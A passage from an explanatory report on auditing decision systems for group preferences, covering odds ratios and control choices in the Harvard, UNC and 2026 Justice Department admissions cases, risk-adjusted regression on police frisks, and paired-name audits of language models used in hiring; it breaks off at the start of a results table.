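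The same odds ratio produces very different changes depending on where the applicant starts:

| Starting chance | With an odds ratio of 43.5 | With an odds ratio of 29 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 30.5% | 22.7% |
| 5% | 69.6% | 60.4% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 87.9% |
| 50% | 97.8% | 96.7% |

A racial preference adds few percentage points to an applicant's chance of admission when that chance is already close to zero or close to 100%. It adds the most for applicants in between.

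Another drawback of odds ratios is that they grow as the auditor's model improves, even if the preference stays the same. Suppose that half the applicants in each group are strong and half are weak. Strong applicants have a 50% chance of admission in group A and a 90% chance in group B. Weak applicants have a 10% chance in A and a 50% chance in B. The odds ratio is 9 for both strong and weak applicants. An auditor whose records do not distinguish the two would find admission rates of 30% for A and 70% for B, an odds ratio of only 5.4. The average gap in admission rates is 40 percentage points in both analyses.

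Part of the increase from 11 to 43 at Harvard therefore reflects a better-fitting model rather than a larger preference. For out-of-state applicants to UNC, the full model gives an odds ratio of about 474. Arcidiacono and colleagues themselves call such ratios "massive and not particularly informative."

### The Justice Department's 2026 findings

Since May 2026, the Justice Department has accused several medical and law schools of continuing to use race in admissions. Higher Ed Dive counted six by the end of August, and the department accused UCLA's law school in October.

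In its findings letter on Yale's medical school, the Justice Department (2026) wrote that a Black applicant had "as much as 29 times higher odds" of getting an interview than an Asian applicant with similar academic credentials. If the Asian applicant's chance was 5%, 29 times the odds would give the Black applicant a chance of about 60%, which is 12 times as high. If the Asian applicant's chance was 50%, the Black applicant's would be about 97%, or not quite twice as high. The department gave no interview rates in the letter, so readers cannot tell which example is closer to the actual difference.

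Harmeet Dhillon, who heads the department's Civil Rights Division, then treated the odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities. She wrote on X that a Black applicant was "29 times more likely to be invited to interview," according to The College Fix's *DOJ accuses Yale of defying Supreme Court with racial preferences in admissions*. When the odds ratio is 29, the ratio of probabilities is always smaller, and it comes close to 29 only when the comparison group's chance of an interview is well below 1%.

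The department also called its review preliminary and published no model, list of controls or margin of error. "As much as" suggests that 29 was the highest of several estimates. These omissions matter because the choice of controls can greatly change an odds ratio. In the Harvard data, the odds ratio for Black applicants compared with Asian Americans is 1.6 in the sparse model and 17 after adding controls for academics. In the full model, it is 69 for men who were not disadvantaged. The department's wording suggests that it controlled only for academic credentials. If so, its figure is more comparable to Harvard's 17 than to the 69, although the department's figure concerns interviews and Harvard's concerns admission.

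The rest of the department's statistics on Yale describe only the students who got in. In the class entering in 2025, the median score on the MCAT, the medical school entrance test, was 518 for Black students and 517 for Hispanic students, against 524 for white and Asian students. The department treats such gaps as evidence that Yale set different standards, but because of inframarginality, medians can differ even when everyone faces the same cut-off. In its letter, the department also wrongly stated that Black and Hispanic scores had both declined in 2025. Its own tables show the Black median rising from 517 to 518.

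The Justice Department relied on similar comparisons for UCLA's medical school. California Globe reports that the median MCAT score in the class entering in 2023 was 507 for Black and Latino students and 514 for white and Asian students. The Justice Department (2026) also announced that UCLA's law school had rejected white and Asian applicants with the same scores on the LSAT, the law school entrance test, as Black and Hispanic applicants it admitted. The department concluded that the rejected applicants "would have been admitted" had they been Black or Hispanic.

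That conclusion does not follow, because any school that considers anything besides one test score will reject some people and admit others with the same score. In the previous section, the system that treated both groups identically still rejected 270 members of A in the less qualified band and advanced 30 members of B in that band. To find a preference, the department would have to compare the admission rates of each race at the same LSAT score, and then account for the rest of each applicant's file.

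The department also reported that half of the Black applicants admitted to UCLA's law school in 2024 and 2025 had LSAT scores at or below the 10th percentile of admitted white applicants. Arcidiacono and colleagues report a comparable figure for UNC, where half of the Black applicants admitted from North Carolina ranked at or below the 10th percentile of admitted white applicants. But their ranking uses an index of all the recorded characteristics, each weighted by its importance in UNC's decisions, so the gap is much harder to attribute to strengths outside a single test.

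The evidence on the University of California, Davis, medical school is somewhat stronger. The Justice Department found that the school admitted Black and Hispanic applicants at up to six times the rate for white and Asian applicants, even though their academic qualifications were lower on average. This comparison includes everyone who applied, so inframarginality cannot explain the difference in rates. Either the school gave a preference, or the Black and Hispanic applicants had other qualities that more than made up for their lower scores. A reader cannot tell which without a model that includes those qualities.

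All three universities reject the findings about their medical schools. Yale replied that it reviews each applicant individually and uses no racial quotas or preferences, according to Duke Law's *Yale University US DOJ investigation of medical school*. By July, however, it was discussing a possible settlement with the department. UCLA denied breaking the law. UC Davis called its process "rigorous, individualized, and merit-based," as quoted in Insurance Journal's *DOJ Accuses UC Davis School of Medicine of Racial Discrimination in Admissions* (2026). Outside experts have also questioned the government's evidence and analysis, according to Times Higher Education's *Medical School admissions investigated by US government* (2026).

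Individual review does not rule out a preference. Harvard and UNC also reviewed applicants individually, and the economists could still predict most of their decisions. The department's accusations may be correct, and its case against Yale also rests on internal documents. But its published numbers do not establish how large a preference was. The department has Yale's applicant-level data and could publish admission rates by decile or a complete regression.

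### An audit with few controls

A statistician can publish a complete model even when the records are limited. *Racial Preferences at a Texas Medical School* (Puelz, 2026) analyzed 11,242 applications to Texas Tech's medical school in 2021 and 2022, before the Supreme Court's ruling. The files contained grades, MCAT scores, race, gender and situational judgment test scores, but nothing on interviews, letters or clinical experience.

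The school admitted 6.5% of white applicants, 5.2% of Asian applicants, 4.4% of Hispanic applicants and 3.0% of Black applicants. After controlling for the recorded characteristics, Puelz found that Black and Hispanic applicants had somewhat better chances of admission than white applicants, while Asian applicants had worse chances.

| Compared with white applicants | Coefficient | Standard error | Odds ratio |
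|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Black | 0.30 | 0.21 | 1.35 |
| Hispanic | 0.19 | 0.14 | 1.21 |
| Asian | −0.49 | 0.11 | 0.61 |

Puelz concludes that there is strong evidence of a preference for Black and Hispanic applicants over both white and Asian applicants, but the table supports only part of that conclusion. A coefficient is usually considered statistically significant if it is at least about twice its standard error, and only the Asian coefficient meets that threshold. The advantages of Black and Hispanic applicants over white applicants could be due to chance.

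The decile figures are also fragile. In the seventh decile, the school admitted 14.9% of Black applicants and 7.5% of white applicants, but the 14.9% was only seven people out of 47. In the sixth decile, white applicants had the higher admission rate.

The model also fits much less well than the Harvard model, with a pseudo-R² of about 0.1, calculated from the log-likelihood Puelz reports. Most of what determined admission at Texas Tech is missing from the data, so even the statistically significant gap for Asian applicants could reflect something other than race. Puelz's audit is weaker evidence than the Harvard study, but it includes the standard errors, so readers can see which estimates are imprecise.

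### Three ways to remove a preference

Auditors can also use the estimated coefficients to simulate what would have happened without the preference. Setting the coefficients for race to zero gives each applicant a new chance of admission, *p*⁰, alongside the original chance, *p*. Arcidiacono and colleagues use these two numbers in three calculations.

The average marginal effect measures how much the preference raised the chances of a typical applicant from the group. For a group with *N* applicants, it is the average difference between the two chances:

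average marginal effect = (1/*N*) Σ (*pᵢ* − *pᵢ*⁰)

In the screening example, removing the preference means selecting B's applicants in each band at the same rate as A's. Those rates are 60% for B's 100 highly qualified applicants and 10% for its 300 less qualified ones, which gives 60 + 30 = 90 selections. B's selections fall from 130 to 90 and its selection rate from 32.5% to 22.5%, so the average marginal effect is 10 percentage points.

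Removing the preference in the model lowers the average chance of admission for Black applicants to Harvard from 9.54% to 2.25%, a drop of 7.29 percentage points. The preference therefore made their average chance about 4.2 times as high. (The 9.54% is above Harvard's actual rate of 7.6% for Black applicants partly because the model excludes some people whose records made rejection certain.) The factor of 4.2 is consistent with an odds ratio of 43 because many Black applicants had almost no chance with or without the preference.

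Instead of all applicants, an auditor might ask about those who got in. How many of them would still have been selected? People who were admitted probably had unrecorded strengths, and the calculation should give them credit for those. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new information, does this:

P(admitted without the preference | admitted with it) = *p*⁰ / *p*

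The general rule also multiplies by the chance that someone who would get in without the preference would also get in with it. Because the preference only helps members of the group, that chance is 1 and the factor can be left out.

A highly qualified member of B whom the screening system advanced has a 60/70, or 86%, chance of advancing without the preference. For a less qualified member, the chance is 10/20, or 50%. Applying these chances to the 70 highly qualified and 60 less qualified members who advanced again gives 60 + 30 = 90 people, or 69% of the original 130. The two calculations always agree when they cover the same applicants, since both compare the same expected totals. The Bayes formula also gives an estimate for each individual. A Black applicant whose chance of admission to Harvard was 69.6% with the preference and 5% without it would, once admitted, have only about a 7% chance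 of being admitted without the preference.

| | Average chance with the preference | Average chance without it | Share of those admitted who would remain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harvard, Black | 9.54% | 2.25% | 30% |
| Harvard, Hispanic | 7.16% | 2.97% | 46% |
| UNC out of state, Black | 17.1% | 1.5% | 9% |
| UNC out of state, Hispanic | 20.3% | 6.0% | 29% |
| UNC in state, Black | 30.5% | 17.8% | 58% |
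| UNC in state, Hispanic | 41.0% | 31.2% | 76% |

Harvard's 30% is higher than 2.25/9.54, or about 24%, because the 30% also covers athletes, children of alumni and the other applicants left out of the main analysis. The table also shows why an auditor should report chances of admission as well as differences. The preference for Black applicants added more percentage points for in-state applicants at UNC than for applicants at Harvard (12.7 against 7.29), but it raised their average chance of admission by only about 70% at UNC and more than quadrupled it at Harvard.

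Both calculations leave places empty. In the screening example, 210 members of A and 90 members of B would advance, for a total of 300, although the system originally advanced 340. Refilling the class corrects this by making admission slightly easier for everyone until the total is back where it started. If *sᵢ* is an applicant's log-odds of admission without the preference and *M* is the number of applicants from all groups, the analyst looks for the constant *φ* that satisfies:

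(1/*M*) Σ [*e*^(*sᵢ* + *φ*) / (1 + *e*^(*sᵢ* + *φ*))] = the actual overall admission rate

In the screening example, *φ* is about 0.26, which raises the selection rate to 66% for highly qualified applicants and 12.6% for less qualified ones, regardless of group.

| Screening example | From A | From B | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Actual selections | 210 | 130 | 340 |
| Preference removed | 210 | 90 | 300 |
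| Preference removed and places refilled | 236 | 104 | 340 |

B therefore loses about 26 places, not 40. This estimate depends slightly on which group's rates the auditor starts with. If the auditor gave everyone B's original rates and then tightened the standard until 340 people advanced, B would keep about 108 places. The two methods would give the same result if the preference multiplied the odds of advancing by the same amount in both bands.

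Refilling the classes at Harvard and UNC produces these numbers:

| Admitted applicants | Harvard, actual | Harvard, refilled | UNC out of state, actual | UNC out of state, refilled | UNC in state, actual | UNC in state, refilled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Black | 1,163 | 324 | 1,605 | 208 | 2,374 | 1,532 |
| Hispanic | 1,188 | 581 | 1,821 | 738 | 1,470 | 1,212 |
| Asian American | 2,013 | 2,812 | 2,698 | 3,260 | 3,223 | 3,370 |
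| White | 2,704 | 3,195 | 6,954 | 8,878 | 18,865 | 19,889 |

In the simulation, setting every race coefficient to zero reduces the Black share of Harvard's admitted applicants from 15.5% to 4.3%. Harvard's other preferences stay in place, including the one for disadvantaged applicants. Admitting people on academics alone would reduce the share to less than 1%. The large gain for Asian Americans comes partly from removing the preferences for other groups and partly from removing the penalty that the model finds against Asian Americans, which Harvard disputes.

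Puelz used the same method to refill 518 places at Texas Tech. Asian applicants gained 55 places, while Hispanic applicants lost 20 and Black applicants lost nine. White applicants lost 22, which doesn't fit well with the conclusion that the school had favored other groups at their expense.

### Forecasts and the classes admitted after 2023

All these results assume that the same people apply and that the university gives every characteristic except race the same weight as before. Arcidiacono and colleagues say they refill the class to measure the preference, not to predict what a ban would do. They cite research showing that selective public universities in California responded to a ban by putting less emphasis on academics and more on coming from a less affluent family. Applicants respond too. If Harvard rejects more strong Black applicants, some may apply to UNC and partly offset its loss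 of Black students.

The classes admitted since the Supreme Court's 2023 decision are therefore only a rough check. Harvard reported that the Black share of entering students who disclosed their race fell from 18% in 2023 to 14% in 2024 and 11.5% in 2025. The Asian American share stayed at 37% in 2024 and rose to 41% in 2025. At UNC, the Black share of new students fell from 10.5% to 7.8% in 2024.

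Racial shares mostly moved in the directions calculated, but the declines were smaller. Harvard's Black share fell by about 36% over two years, while the refilled class implied a 72% drop. The figures cover different groups. Harvard's announcements count enrolled students, including athletes and children of alumni, but leave out anyone who did not report a race. The economists counted typical applicants whom Harvard admitted a decade earlier. Harvard may also have recruited differently, given more weight to disadvantage, or learned about race from essays, or the original estimate may have been too high. A university that secretly kept part of its preference would also show a smaller decline, and enrollment figures alone cannot separate that explanation from the others.

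The Justice Department draws a firmer conclusion from Yale's figures, arguing that Yale must have willfully ignored the ruling. Yale had earlier told the Supreme Court, in a brief it joined, that no workable race-neutral alternative would produce the level of diversity it wanted, yet the score gaps between admitted students of different races hardly changed after the ruling. But score gaps don't measure diversity, and they could persist even if every applicant faced the same standard. A better test would be to run the same model on complete applicant files from before and after 2023 and see whether the race coefficients shrank. Puelz offers the Texas Tech results as a baseline for such a comparison.

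## Which applicant characteristics to hold constant

Every estimate in an admissions-style audit depends on which applicant characteristics it holds constant, and the opposing economists in the Harvard case disagreed about which to include. Both accepted that Harvard gave Black and Hispanic applicants a substantial preference, though they differed on its size. They reached opposite conclusions about whether Harvard penalized Asian American applicants compared with white ones. Harvard denied doing so, so this part of the case most resembles an audit of an AI system whose operator does not admit to any group preference.

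### Omitted, included and tainted controls

Omitted-variable bias arises when an auditor leaves out a characteristic that affected the decisions and is more common in one group. In the screening example, leaving out qualification made B look slightly disadvantaged even though the system favored B. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of loan officers who consider payment history. If payment history differs by race and is missing from the records, a regression can wrongly indicate discrimination by officers who applied the same standard to everyone.

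Controlling for everything available can cause the opposite error, included-variable bias, in which an auditor holds constant something that should not excuse a difference between groups. Suppose Duke Power had 100 Black applicants, 20 with diplomas, and 100 white applicants, 60 with diplomas. If it hired half of the diploma holders in each group and nobody else, it would hire 10 Black and 30 white applicants. An auditor who controlled for diplomas would find no racial gap, because diploma holders in both groups were hired at the same rate, even though the workers were challenging the diploma requirement itself.

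The same error can hide intentional discrimination. Lenders once refused mortgages to people from minority neighborhoods, a practice called redlining. Jung and colleagues point out that a regression that controlled for neighborhood would have shown no evidence of racial discrimination.

A tainted control is a control that may already reflect the preference being tested for. Suppose 100 equally skilled people from each of two groups apply to a firm, and an interviewer marks some as having a good attitude. The firm hires half of those with the mark and a tenth of those without it.

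| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Given the mark | 60 | 40 |
| Hired with the mark | 30 | 20 |
| Hired without the mark | 4 | 6 |
| Hired in total | 34 | 26 |

A's hiring rate is 8 percentage points higher, but the gap disappears if the auditor controls for the interviewer's mark for attitude. The same hiring records could arise in two ways. If the interviewer simply favored A, controlling for the mark hides a real preference. But if more members of A really did have a good attitude, and the job requires one, an auditor who leaves the mark out will find a preference that doesn't exist.

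The true effect can also lie between the two regression estimates. If 50 members of B deserved the mark and the interviewer withheld it from ten of them, fair marking would have raised B's hires from 26 to 30. The preference therefore reduced B's hires by four, which neither regression shows.

### Harvard's personal rating

*The Disparate Impacts of College Admissions Policies on Asian American Applicants* (2023) describes an Education Department investigation of Harvard more than 30 years earlier. The investigators found no quota, but concluded that Asian American applicants had a lower chance of admission than white students with similar academic qualifications.

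Harvard admitted Asian American and white applicants at about the same rate, excluding athletes, children of alumni and the other special categories described earlier. Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Ransom (2022), in *Asian American Discrimination in Harvard Admissions*, argue that Asian Americans faced a penalty despite these nearly equal rates. White applicants outnumbered Asian Americans by 42% overall, but Asian Americans outnumbered white applicants by over 45% in the top tenth by grades and test scores. In the paper's preferred model, treating Asian American applicants as white would raise their average chance of admission by about 1 percentage point, or 19%. That is roughly 400 more admissions over six years, before accounting for the limited number of places.

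Their preferred model leaves out the personal rating, which is Harvard admissions officers' score for qualities such as likeability, courage and kindness. The federal district court in Massachusetts found that 21.3% of typical white applicants and 17.6% of typical Asian American applicants got one of the top two scores. In the top academic decile, the figures were 29.6% and 22.2%.

To show that race affected these scores, Arcidiacono and his colleagues modeled the personal rating, controlling for academic records, family background, high school, and the other ratings except the overall one. By their estimate, an average Asian American applicant had a 17.8% chance of a high personal rating and would have had a 21.6% chance if treated as white. Alumni interviewers, who met the applicants, gave high personal ratings to Asian American and white applicants at similar rates. The economists also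 found no Asian American disadvantage in UNC's ratings of applicants' personal qualities.

In *Rebuttal Report of David Card, Ph.D* (2018), David Card, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Harvard's expert witness, defends including the rating. He points out that admissions officers read personal essays and the full text of recommendation letters, which the economists did not have as data. Differences in those documents could explain the gap in ratings. If so, leaving out the rating removes the best available measure of something Harvard legitimately values.

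Card also accuses Arcidiacono of reading the evidence selectively. Asian American applicants received better academic and extracurricular ratings than their recorded characteristics predicted. Arcidiacono attributed those unexplained advantages to strengths missing from the data, but the unexplained disadvantage in the personal rating to bias.

The online appendix to *Asian American Discrimination in Harvard Admissions* gives a reason for the different treatment. The unexplained advantages in the academic and extracurricular ratings shrank as the economists added controls, so more detailed records might explain the rest. In the personal rating, Asian American applicants scored lower despite being stronger on the recorded characteristics that predict a high score. The racial groups' order by unexplained advantage was the exact reverse of their order on those characteristics. The only other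 rating with that pattern was the overall rating, in which Harvard acknowledged considering race.

This is a reasonable answer, but it again assumes that recorded and unrecorded strengths are correlated. Someone with excellent grades and a long list of activities may still write a dull essay. The alumni ratings are better evidence of a preference because they come from different raters, although an interview and an essay may show different qualities.

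### Which applicants and which background facts

The experts also disagreed about whether to include the special-category applicants, who made up about 30% of each admitted class. Card included them because Harvard considered them in the same process as everyone else. He warned that if an auditor drops groups that show no penalty, the remaining data will tend to show one by chance.

In *Rebuttal Expert Report of Peter S. Arcidiacono*, Arcidiacono (2018) answers that a penalty against a group need not affect all its members. A law firm might discriminate against Black women while treating Black men and other women fairly, and a regression with a single race effect would probably miss it. Arcidiacono didn't claim that Harvard penalized Asian American athletes or children of alumni, but more than 97% of Asian American applicants were not in those or any other special categories. Both warnings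 apply to AI systems, which may favor a group only for certain jobs. An auditor can heed both by choosing the subgroups before looking at the results.

Card and Arcidiacono also disagreed about parental occupation. Card controlled for it because admissions officers saw it and it described family background in detail. Arcidiacono concluded that the data were unreliable. The records listed no self-employed fathers for the class of 2014 but 2,134 for the class of 2015, and the number of unemployed fathers fell from 1,300 for the class of 2017 to 5 for the class of 2018. He and his colleagues also cite an internal email from a Harvard employee who had accidentally cut one parent's employer from the sheets that admissions officers read. The employee wondered how important the information was, since colleagues had only just noticed it was missing.

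Card responded by estimating a separate model for each year, so that year-to-year changes in how Harvard coded occupations would matter less. He also argued that applicants compete only with others in the same year. Arcidiacono preferred to combine the years because each separate model has well over 200 variables and only about 2,000 admitted students. This choice made little difference to the estimated penalty.

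An article in City Journal, a magazine published by the free-market think tank Manhattan Institute, compiles a sequence of estimates from Card's report. Each row includes the changes made in the rows above it.

| Model | Asian American gap, in percentage points | Statistically significant? |
|---|---:|---|
| Arcidiacono's preferred model | −1.02 | Yes |
| Special-category applicants added, years separated | −0.79 | Yes |
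| Personal rating added | −0.38 | Yes |
| Parental occupation added | −0.19 | No |

With further adjustments, Card's estimates ranged from a penalty of 0.05 points to an advantage of 0.02. In this sequence, adding the personal rating changes the gap most, but the gap stays statistically significant until Card adds parental occupation. His finding of no evidence of bias therefore depends on including both disputed controls.

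A statistically insignificant gap also does not show that there was no penalty. Card reports a standard error of 0.14 for his own model. If the −0.19 estimate is about as precise, the data are compatible with anything from a penalty of nearly half a point to a slight advantage.

### What the courts made of the statistics

Prominent economists filed briefs on both sides. The *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors of Economics* (2020) called Card's analyses "methodologically sound," while a group led by Michael Keane supported Arcidiacono on several of the main disputes. The federal district court in Massachusetts found both approaches defensible and combined them.

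| Choice | Arcidiacono | Card | Trial court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal rating | Leave out | Include | Consider both |
| Special-category applicants | Leave out | Include | Include |
| Parental occupation | Leave out | Include | Include |
| Years of application | Combine | Separate | Separate |
| Let the effect of disadvantage vary by race | Yes | No | Yes |

The court's combined model showed a penalty for Asian American applicants of well below 1 percentage point, which was statistically significant only when the model left out the personal rating. The court accepted that Asian American applicants got lower personal ratings under any reasonable set of controls, and Harvard offered no competing model of the rating. The judge wrote that the gap between white and Asian American applicants' ratings had not been "fully and satisfactorily explained."

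The judge nevertheless concluded that most of the disparity in personal ratings probably came from recommendation letters, high school experiences or real differences in personal qualities. Among students with the second-highest academic rating, about 43% of white applicants had very strong recommendations, compared with 37% of Asian Americans. The judge also believed the admissions officers who testified that they had not used race in the personal rating. She thought a slight unconscious bias was possible, but found no intentional discrimination.

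The appeals court (First Circuit, 2020) upheld the decision and agreed with the trial judge that comparing applicants within academic deciles probably gives too much weight to grades and test scores. According to the Harvard Law Review, the court also accepted the model that included the personal rating, because leaving the rating out would cause omitted-variable bias. To explain group differences in the rating, the court suggested that white applicants might have attended schools where teachers had more time to write strong letters. Arcidiacono's model of the rating already controlled for family disadvantage, type of high school and the strength of recommendations, so the quality of letters could explain the remaining differences only through details those controls missed.

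The Supreme Court later ruled against Harvard for its open use of race, which did not require settling this dispute. The lower courts had decided that SFFA's evidence did not prove intentional discrimination, which is different from showing that the personal rating was free of racial preference. An auditor deciding whether a rating is safe to use as a control should require more than a finding that discrimination was not proved.

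The timing of the data also matters. When Arcidiacono and his colleagues applied Card's yearly models to typical applicants, they estimated a penalty in every year except the last, the class of 2019. That was the only class in the data that Harvard selected after SFFA sued. The trial judge thought any unconscious bias might have faded once Harvard faced the accusation. An auditor of an AI system should therefore try to get decisions made before the operator knew about the audit.

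### Comparing people with the same expected outcome

Risk-adjusted regression, one of the two methods Grossman and colleagues prefer, removes the need to argue over each control separately. It compares people with the same estimated risk or qualification, so a characteristic counts only to the extent that it predicts the outcome the decision-maker cares about.

Jung and colleagues, who introduced the method, applied it to 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police from 2008 to 2011. Officers may frisk someone they have stopped if they suspect a weapon, and the records show whether they found one.

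The first step is to estimate each person's risk:

*μ* = P(officers would find a weapon if they frisked this person, given everything recorded)

The researchers trained a model on people whom officers frisked in 2008 and 2009, then used it to estimate risk for everyone stopped in 2010 and 2011. They included race among the predictors because leaving out group membership can distort the estimates. For example, women commit fewer new crimes than men with similar criminal records, so a model that ignores sex overstates women's risk.

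In the second step, a logistic regression compares frisk rates at equal risk:

log-odds of a frisk = *θ* + *g*(*μ*)

Here *θ* is the effect of belonging to a group, set to zero for white pedestrians, and *g* is a flexible function that lets the frisk rate vary with risk. The table gives the results as odds ratios.

| Odds of a frisk compared with white pedestrians | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---:|---:|
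| No controls | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| All recorded characteristics as controls | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Equal estimated risk | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Equal estimated risk and similar location | 2.0 | 1.6 |

The gap at equal risk is larger than the gap with no controls because the white pedestrians whom officers stopped were more likely to be carrying weapons. An estimated 2.7% of them were, compared with 1.5% of Black and 1.7% of Hispanic pedestrians who were stopped. The ordinary regression gives a much smaller gap partly because it controls for reasons such as "furtive movements," which were correlated with race but predicted weapons poorly. That label is also the officer's own judgment, so the control could be tainted as well as irrelevant.

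The third step tests how much an unrecorded factor could change the result. For example, an officer might notice a suspicious answer that the form doesn't capture. The researchers imagined a hidden yes-or-no characteristic that could multiply the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon by up to three each. Any share of each racial group could have it. They searched for the combinations that made the racial gap in frisk rates largest and smallest. Even when the gap was smallest, officers frisked Black and Hispanic people more often than white people who were equally likely to be carrying a weapon.

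To check whether tripling the odds was a severe enough test, they built simulated data with a known correct answer. They then deleted 20 characteristics describing the circumstances of each stop. The sensitivity test's range still contained the correct answer.

The simulation also shows a limit on what the method can prove. The researchers generated the simulated frisks without using race, yet at equal risk the odds of a frisk were 1.6 times as high for Black pedestrians and 1.7 times as high for Hispanic ones. The gap arose because the simulated officers acted on characteristics that differed by race and had little to do with weapons. An ordinary regression with all the controls correctly showed that race itself played no part. An auditor who finds a gap at equal risk therefore knows that similarly qualified people fare differently, but still has to find out why.

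The method also requires a single outcome that everyone agrees on. Finding weapons is a plausible purpose for a frisk, but Harvard wanted scholars, athletes, future leaders and a varied class, so the economists had no single outcome to predict.

### What could replace the academic index

An auditor of an AI system needs a measure of applicants' qualifications to hold constant, like the grades and test scores used at Harvard. The system's own score is the easiest to get but usually the worst choice, because it may already include the preference. Suppose a system secretly adds ten points to the score of every member of group B, then advances everyone with an adjusted score of at least 70. Everyone with an adjusted score of 75 advances and everyone with 65 fails, whatever their group, so an auditor who holds that score constant will find no preference.

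Scores from the pymetrics models described earlier have the same problem as controls. Since the researchers counted every score above 0.5 as a recommendation, Black and white applicants with the same score necessarily got the same result. Comparing people with equal scores will still reveal whether an employer sets a lower cut-off for one group, or whether recruiters overrule the system more often for its members.

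Human ratings may be better, especially if the raters used clear criteria and did not know applicants' groups. But an AI system may have learned from the same people's ratings. If recruiters underrated members of A for years and the system imitates them, the ratings and the decisions will agree, and the audit will find nothing. Drawing on the Harvard dispute, the auditor can compare the ratings with those of people who had no part in training the system, and see whether the gap between groups shrinks or grows as more information about applicants becomes available.

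Later performance comes closest to what an employer or lender wants to know. Lenders can measure it fairly objectively by whether a borrower repays. But employers see performance only for the people they hire, who may differ from rejected applicants with similar records.

The screening example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose that 20% of less qualified applicants in each group would do the job well, and that the system uses signs of ability missing from the auditor's records. The employer hires everyone who advances. Among the less qualified applicants hired, 15 of the 30 from A and 24 of the 60 from B do well. The auditor would estimate from these results that less qualified applicants have a 50% chance of success in A and 40% in B, although the true figure is 20% for both. The audit would therefore overstate the system's preference for B.

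Performance reviews can also favor one group. If supervisors overrate members of B, the auditor will overestimate how qualified B's applicants are, and favoring them will look justified. Sales figures and error counts depend less on a supervisor's opinion, but a supervisor can still distort them by giving members of B the best customers.

### What complete access to the software changes

Card's best argument for holding the personal rating constant was that admissions officers had read essays and letters the economists never saw. An auditor of an AI system may be able to get every input, including the exact text of each résumé and the version of the software that processed it. No unseen quality of an applicant could then explain the system's decision. But the auditor may still have to turn the text into variables, and crude variables can leave out something the system used.

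Even an auditor who has every input can't tell from them how rejected applicants would have performed. Human decision-makers are inconsistent, so they sometimes accept one person and reject another with a nearly identical file. The accepted person's performance gives some indication of how the rejected one would have done. Software with a fixed cut-off never accepts anyone below it, so the auditor has to guess how those applicants would have done from the results of people above the cut-off, or persuade the employer to advance a few of them at random.

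The auditor must also decide which inputs count as qualifications. Suppose a system adds a skills test score to a communication score that it calculates from a recorded interview, and advances everyone with a total of at least 70. A model with both scores predicts every decision and shows no effect of group membership, whether the communication score measures how clearly applicants explain things or rewards the accent most common in group A. If the auditor leaves out the communication score, the model predicts less well and may show a preference for A. An auditor who chooses the model that predicts best would therefore keep the communication score, even if it was the source of the preference.

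The Harvard model's close fit was evidence that few important characteristics were missing from it, but a good fit can't show that a control is untainted. Card and Arcidiacono, for example, both left Harvard's overall rating out of their models because race affected it, even though including it would surely have improved their predictions. To check whether a control is untainted, the auditor needs evidence from outside the decision records, such as a study of whether communication scores predict how well people do the job.

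## Rerunning an AI system with the applicant's group changed or erased

The economists in the Harvard case had only one decision for each applicant, so they built a model of Harvard's past decisions and changed an applicant's race in the model to estimate what Harvard would have decided. An auditor who can run an AI system does not need such a model, because the auditor can submit an application, change the detail that signals the applicant's group, and resubmit it to see whether the decision changes.

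Running the system on two copies of an application that differ only in the applicant's group removes much of what the opposing experts argued about. Both copies have the same grades, job history and essays, so the auditor doesn't need control variables, which could be tainted. The auditor also assigns each copy's group, so it doesn't matter whether anyone recorded the real applicant's group. But the auditor needs permission to run the system, realistic applications, and a detail that signals the group and nothing else.

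### Counting the pairs that disagree

Researchers ran paired tests on human employers long before they ran them on software. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, and reported in 2004 that distinctively white names drew 50% more callbacks than distinctively Black names. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies and found a gap of 1.6 percentage points in favor of white names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) applied the same design to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

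In most pairs, both copies advance or neither does. Such pairs reveal nothing about the gap. The information is in the discordant pairs, where the two copies get different decisions. Let *b* be the number of pairs in which only the white-named copy advances, *c* the number in which only the Black-named copy does, and *n* the number of all pairs. The gap in selection rates is (*b* − *c*)/*n*. If the name made no difference, each discordant pair would be like a coin toss, and *b* and *c* would be close. McNemar's test measures how far apart they are:

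χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

χ² would exceed 3.84 by chance about 5% of the time. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) put 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications through Gemma 3, a Google model. It approved 12 applicants only under the white name and 10 only under the Black name, so χ² is 1/22, or about 0.05, far below 3.84.

In the screening example, the auditor would run all 1,000 applicants once as members of A and once as members of B. If the preference comes from group membership itself, 300 would advance as A and 400 as B. Suppose 110 advance only as B and 10 only as A. The gap is then 10 percentage points, and χ² is 99²/120, or about 82.

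The test also works where the regression failed, in the case where all of B's members, and nobody else, attended a college that earns extra points. Changing the name doesn't change the college, so the paired test would show that the name has no effect. It would not show whether the college is a proxy for the group.

Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. In the audit by Gao and his colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo produced 1,396 discordant pairs out of 24,024, so the gap has a standard error of about 0.16 percentage points. If the model had called back half of all applicants, comparing 24,024 white applicants with 24,024 unrelated but similar Black applicants would have given a standard error of 0.46 points.

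Language models can give different answers to the same question, even at the setting meant to prevent this. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites earlier work in which a clinical AI agent changed its decision in 8.7% of reruns with nothing altered. Such random changes are as likely to raise *b* as *c*, so they do not create a false gap on average. But they add discordant pairs, which makes a real gap harder to see. An auditor who only counted how often the decision changed with the name would also mistake these random changes for discrimination. The auditor should therefore also rerun some applications unchanged.

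### Fourteen models, 24,024 pairs each

Gao and colleagues took 6,006 real entry-level job postings and wrote four pairs of fictitious candidates for each. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in name. The researchers showed each model one candidate at a time and told it to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone screen.

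| Model | Gap in callback rates, in percentage points | Names favored |
|---|---:|---|
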